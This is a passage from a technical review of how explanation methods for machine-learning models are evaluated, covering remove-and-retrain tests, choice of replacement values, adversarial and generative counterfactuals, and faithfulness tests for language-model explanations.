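| SNLI, Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| SNLI, integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |

On SNLI, Anchors scores better than LIME on sufficiency with standard training, but LIME scores better after Counterfactual Training. The ranking of LIME and random search on comprehensiveness also reverses for BoolQ. Hase and colleagues attribute the generally worse scores after Counterfactual Training to the edited inputs being less unfamiliar to the model. When inputs are unfamiliar, it is easier to find a set of words that pushes the probability close to 0 or 1.

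Another possible reason is that Counterfactual Training teaches a model to keep its answer when most of the words are missing, so removing important words should affect it less. The scores also come from different models, and Edin and colleagues showed that comprehensiveness can differ between models even when every attribution is exact. The table therefore can't show how much of each standard score came from unfamiliar edits.

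### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar edits by training a new model on them. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Calculate an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the edited training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images.

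A larger fall in accuracy when features are removed means a better attribution method. As a check, Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class, and ranked the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed features in that order without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75 per cent of the features and started removing the informative ones.

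They then tested 18 attribution methods on three large image datasets, which required 540 edited datasets, with five models trained on each. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) all did worse than random scores and no better than a Sobel filter, which highlights edges without using the model. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random. Both add noise to many copies of an image and calculate an attribution for each copy. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

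The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. *GANMEX* (2020) says the result mainly indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) makes the related point that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on how much the edited data still reveal about the class.

In the credit example, suppose the bank's model uses only income, and an attribution correctly attributes its predictions entirely to income. After ROAR removes income, the retrained model can use age instead and make the same predictions. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible ROAR result.

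Hooker and colleagues note that redundant features can keep accuracy from falling, so they repeat the test with larger shares of the features removed. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. That seems reasonable, but it makes a good ROAR result more informative than a bad one. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. It suits someone who wants to know which features a dataset's labels depend on. It can't be used to check one applicant's explanation, because it evaluates a whole set of explanations at once.

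*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem, which it calls the Sign issue. Suppose a classifier treats pointed ears as evidence for a fox, although cats have them too. ROAR removes the ears from fox images, where they get high positive scores, but leaves them in cat images, where they count against "cat" and get negative scores. The retrained model can then recognise a cat by its ears alone, because only cats still have them. Cai and colleagues prove that such features become more informative after the removal.

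When ROAR was repeated on three small image datasets with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients again did worse than random scores. Integrated gradients ranked highest of the three methods on one dataset and lowest on another.

They propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, so that a good attribution preserves accuracy. They also train only the model's final layer and leave the rest unchanged, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual training, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. When they kept the top pixels, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets.

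Cai and colleagues support their test by noting that this result matches theory, which favours integrated gradients over the other two methods. That is weak support, because an attribution test is supposed to check whether such expectations are right. The test did contradict theory in one case, when integrated gradients did no better than random scores on a larger transformer model. An earlier experiment by Hooker and colleagues is also a reason for caution. When they kept the top pixels and retrained fully, the test barely distinguished the methods.

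### Choosing the replacement value

Removing a feature from an input requires replacing it with another value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods by deletion and insertion depends heavily on which replacement is used. In the loan model, two exact attributions can swap ranks when the replacement changes.

With the average applicant as the baseline, income contributes 1.2 and debt 0.5. If the baseline is instead an applicant with an income of 0.5, a debt of 1 and average tenure, income contributes 0.6 and debt 1.5, so debt ranks first. This second applicant has a logit of 0.1, just above the threshold, and is the kind of baseline Shanklin and colleagues recommend for explaining refusals. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for both rankings, where lower is better.

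| Order of removal | Features move to the average | Features move to the near-threshold values |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, tenure | 0.637 | 0.629 |
| Debt, income, tenure | 0.684 | 0.564 |

Each ranking scores higher than the other when the test uses its own baseline. The flip test's result also depends on the baseline. No set of features produces a refusal when reset to the average, but income and debt do when moved to the near-threshold values. An evaluator can avoid this mismatch by using the attribution's baseline in the test, but that isn't always possible, because gradients have no baseline and a comparison of several methods usually needs a single replacement.

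The choice of replacement can also make a test rank attribution methods inconsistently. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) removes pixels from images in two orders, most important first and least important first. A good attribution method should do well in both orders. When every removed pixel got the same fixed value, the rankings of eight methods in the two orders had a correlation of 0.01 without retraining the classifier and −0.01 with retraining. One version of integrated gradients ranked last of four in one order and first in the other.

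Part of the problem is that filling a removed region with identical pixels reveals its shape, which a model can use to guess the class. The paper's solution, ROAD, fills each gap by blending the surrounding pixels and adding a little noise. With ROAD, the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.58 without retraining and 0.61 with it. Disagreement between the two orders shows that at least one ranking is unreliable, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD works only for images because it depends on neighbouring pixels being similar.

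Some researchers now repeat the test with a different replacement. *MambaLIFT* (2026) names the average colour as its main replacement in advance, then repeats the test with blurred pixels on the same attributions. This at least shows whether a method's lead depends on a single choice of replacement.

### Class changes that explain little

Resetting income to its mean can produce an odd input by accident. A counterfactual search has the further problem that it selects edits for their effect on the class, so it favors small edits that cross the threshold by exploiting a weakness in the model.

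In images, the smallest edit that makes the model choose another class is often too small to see, which makes the edited image an adversarial example. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, link the problem partly to the number of pixels. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose a linear model gives each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Changing one value over its full range moves the logit by only 0.01. But changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the logit by 7.7 if each change goes in the right direction, which is enough to lower a class's probability from 0.98 to 0.02.

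An adversarial example really does change the predicted class, which is important evidence of how fragile the model is. It doesn't show which parts of the picture led to the original prediction, because every pixel contributed equally to the edit. The standards of validity and closeness don't rule out adversarial examples, which meet both extremely well.

Goldwasser and Hooker avoid such edits by searching over a short list of numbers that describes the image, instead of over its pixels. An encoder turns the image into this list, and a generator turns the list back into an image. The search adjusts the numbers until the classifier's output reaches a target. In theory, this restricts the edits to the kinds of visible changes that the generator has been trained to produce.

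In one example, a classifier mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0 and gave "6" a probability of 0.15. Encoding and regenerating the image raised that probability to 0.27 before the counterfactual search began. After 1,000 steps, the search had lengthened the stroke at the top left and raised the probability to 0.70. An evaluator should therefore compare the final image with the regenerated one rather than the original, to avoid attributing the generator's shift to the edit.

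Goldwasser and Hooker train other models to detect labelled attributes, such as glasses or a smile, to describe what changed. An attribute's score is the change in its detector's output between the original and the counterfactual. Like counts of changed features, these scores describe the edit, so they can include changes that did not help flip the class.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a search limited to realistic images can still exploit a quirk of the classifier, because the classifier's output can vary erratically among those images. Their method, SCE, uses a generative model to keep the images realistic. It also trains a second network to imitate the classifier with a smoother response, and follows that network's gradients. A separate step undoes unnecessary changes by restoring the original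 pixels.

The non-adversarial rate measures whether a class change is more than a quirk. It is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the class predicted by another imitation of the classifier, trained from different random weights. The table compares SCE with three other methods on ResNet-18 classifiers. Each cell gives the share of attempts that changed the original classifier's class, followed by the non-adversarial rate.

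| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 99% / 98% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 78% | 81% / 93% |
| Smiling or not, with a planted copyright tag | 34% / 56% | 89% / 12% | 58% / 15% | 94% / 100% |
| Blond or not | 51% / 80% | 92% / 64% | 75% / 52% | 91% / 98% |
| Benign or malignant tissue | 57% / 29% | 93% / 45% | 78% / 60% | 53% / 100% |

On the faces with copyright tags, the imitation confirmed just 12 per cent of DiME's class changes, or about 11 per cent of all attempts. Counting only class changes makes DiME look successful on these faces.

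The comparison favors SCE because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. If both imitations fail to reproduce the same real feature of the classifier, SCE will avoid that feature and score better on the test as a result. A low rate also doesn't prove that an edit exploited a quirk, since the imitation might be inaccurate in that area.

Another of their experiments tests whether the counterfactuals help repair a classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct answers labels the counterfactuals, and the classifier is retrained with the new data. On the faces with copyright tags, this removed 69.6 per cent of the errors with SCE, 37.8 per cent with ACE and 3.0 per cent with DiME. These results support the same ranking and don't depend on the second imitation.

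### Testing the tests

To check a test, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, and simple models provide some. The loan model's exact contributions and slopes show which readings a test accepts, as did the networks without hidden layers that Mollas and colleagues used. Hooker and colleagues used 16-feature data to check ROAR in the same way. These checks work well for numeric attributions, but a test that passes them may still fail on a deep network.

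Researchers can plant features to run checks on more complex models. Bender and colleagues added the copyright tag so that it often appeared with smiles, which gave the classifier a shortcut at a known position. They also created images of a square on a plain background that differ only in the square's brightness, its horizontal and vertical position, and the background's brightness. They arranged the training images so that the classifier learned to rely on the background. SCE's counterfactuals changed the background about as often as they should have, while ACE's did so 37 per cent as often and DiME's never did. The same images could check numeric attributions, because a faithful attribution should give most of the credit to the background.

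Numeric attributions should at least beat random scores, and if they don't, either the method or the test is at fault. For images, the Sobel filter is a stricter control because it produces plausible rankings without using the model. Random scores can also help evaluate the test itself. Chan and colleagues defined a test's diagnosticity as how often it ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, and used random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Since random scores are easy to beat, a test could do well on this measure and still miss smaller errors.

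Explanations in ordinary sentences have no good equivalent of random scores, because random text isn't an explanation. So Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version represents Rihanna as a researcher and the other represents her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first. Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs for which a test gives the matching explanation a higher score.

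The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. New facts placed in the prompt changed the models' beliefs, and the explanations were written to match. The table averages the published results over both models. Several of the tests alter the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

| Test | What it does | All four tasks | Without analogies |
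|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | Compares the words behind the answer and the explanation | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning, which should not change the answer | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | Makes the same comparison as above | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into the reasoning | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.49 | 0.46 |
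| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps to predict the answer | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual Test | Inserts a random word and checks for a mention | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent test. It scored above 0.50, the score expected from guessing, in all eight combinations of model and task, although the difference was statistically significant in only five. CC-SHAP varied much more. On analogies with the explanation first, it scored 0.94 with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen.

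The analogy results are doubtful because the attempt to change the models' beliefs may have failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring which explanation each model assigned a higher likelihood, expecting it to be the one that matched that model's belief. For analogies, the matching explanation was the likelier one less than half the time. Leaving that task out puts paraphrasing ahead of CC-SHAP, so the order at the top of the table is uncertain.

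The scores near zero are also misleading. Zaman and Srivastava count a pair as a success only if the matching explanation scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. The Counterfactual Test gives a yes-or-no result, and neither prepared explanation is likely to mention a randomly inserted word, so the test probably gave both the same result every time. Its score of zero would then mean that it couldn't distinguish the two explanations, not that it always scored the wrong one higher.

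The same problem affects Zaman and Srivastava's comparison of a yes-or-no measure, which records whether the answer changes, with a continuous one, which records how far the answer's score moves. For filler tokens on Qwen's fact-checking task, the yes-or-no version scored 0.008 and the continuous version 0.824. They conclude that continuous measures are better, and the continuous version clearly finds a difference here. But counting each tie as half a success would greatly raise the yes-or-no score, perhaps to around 0.50. The continuous version also scored below 0.50, no better than guessing, for five of the 16 combinations of test and task they compare.

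The study includes only explanations in words, so these results don't show how well a test grades numeric attributions, but the same design could be extended to them. The income-only and age-only credit models give matching predictions for every real applicant but use different features, so each has an obvious correct attribution. Resetting income alone would identify the correct attribution for each model. Resetting age and income together would keep the edited applicant realistic, but both attributions would predict the same fall of 1.2 logits, so the test could not distinguish between them.
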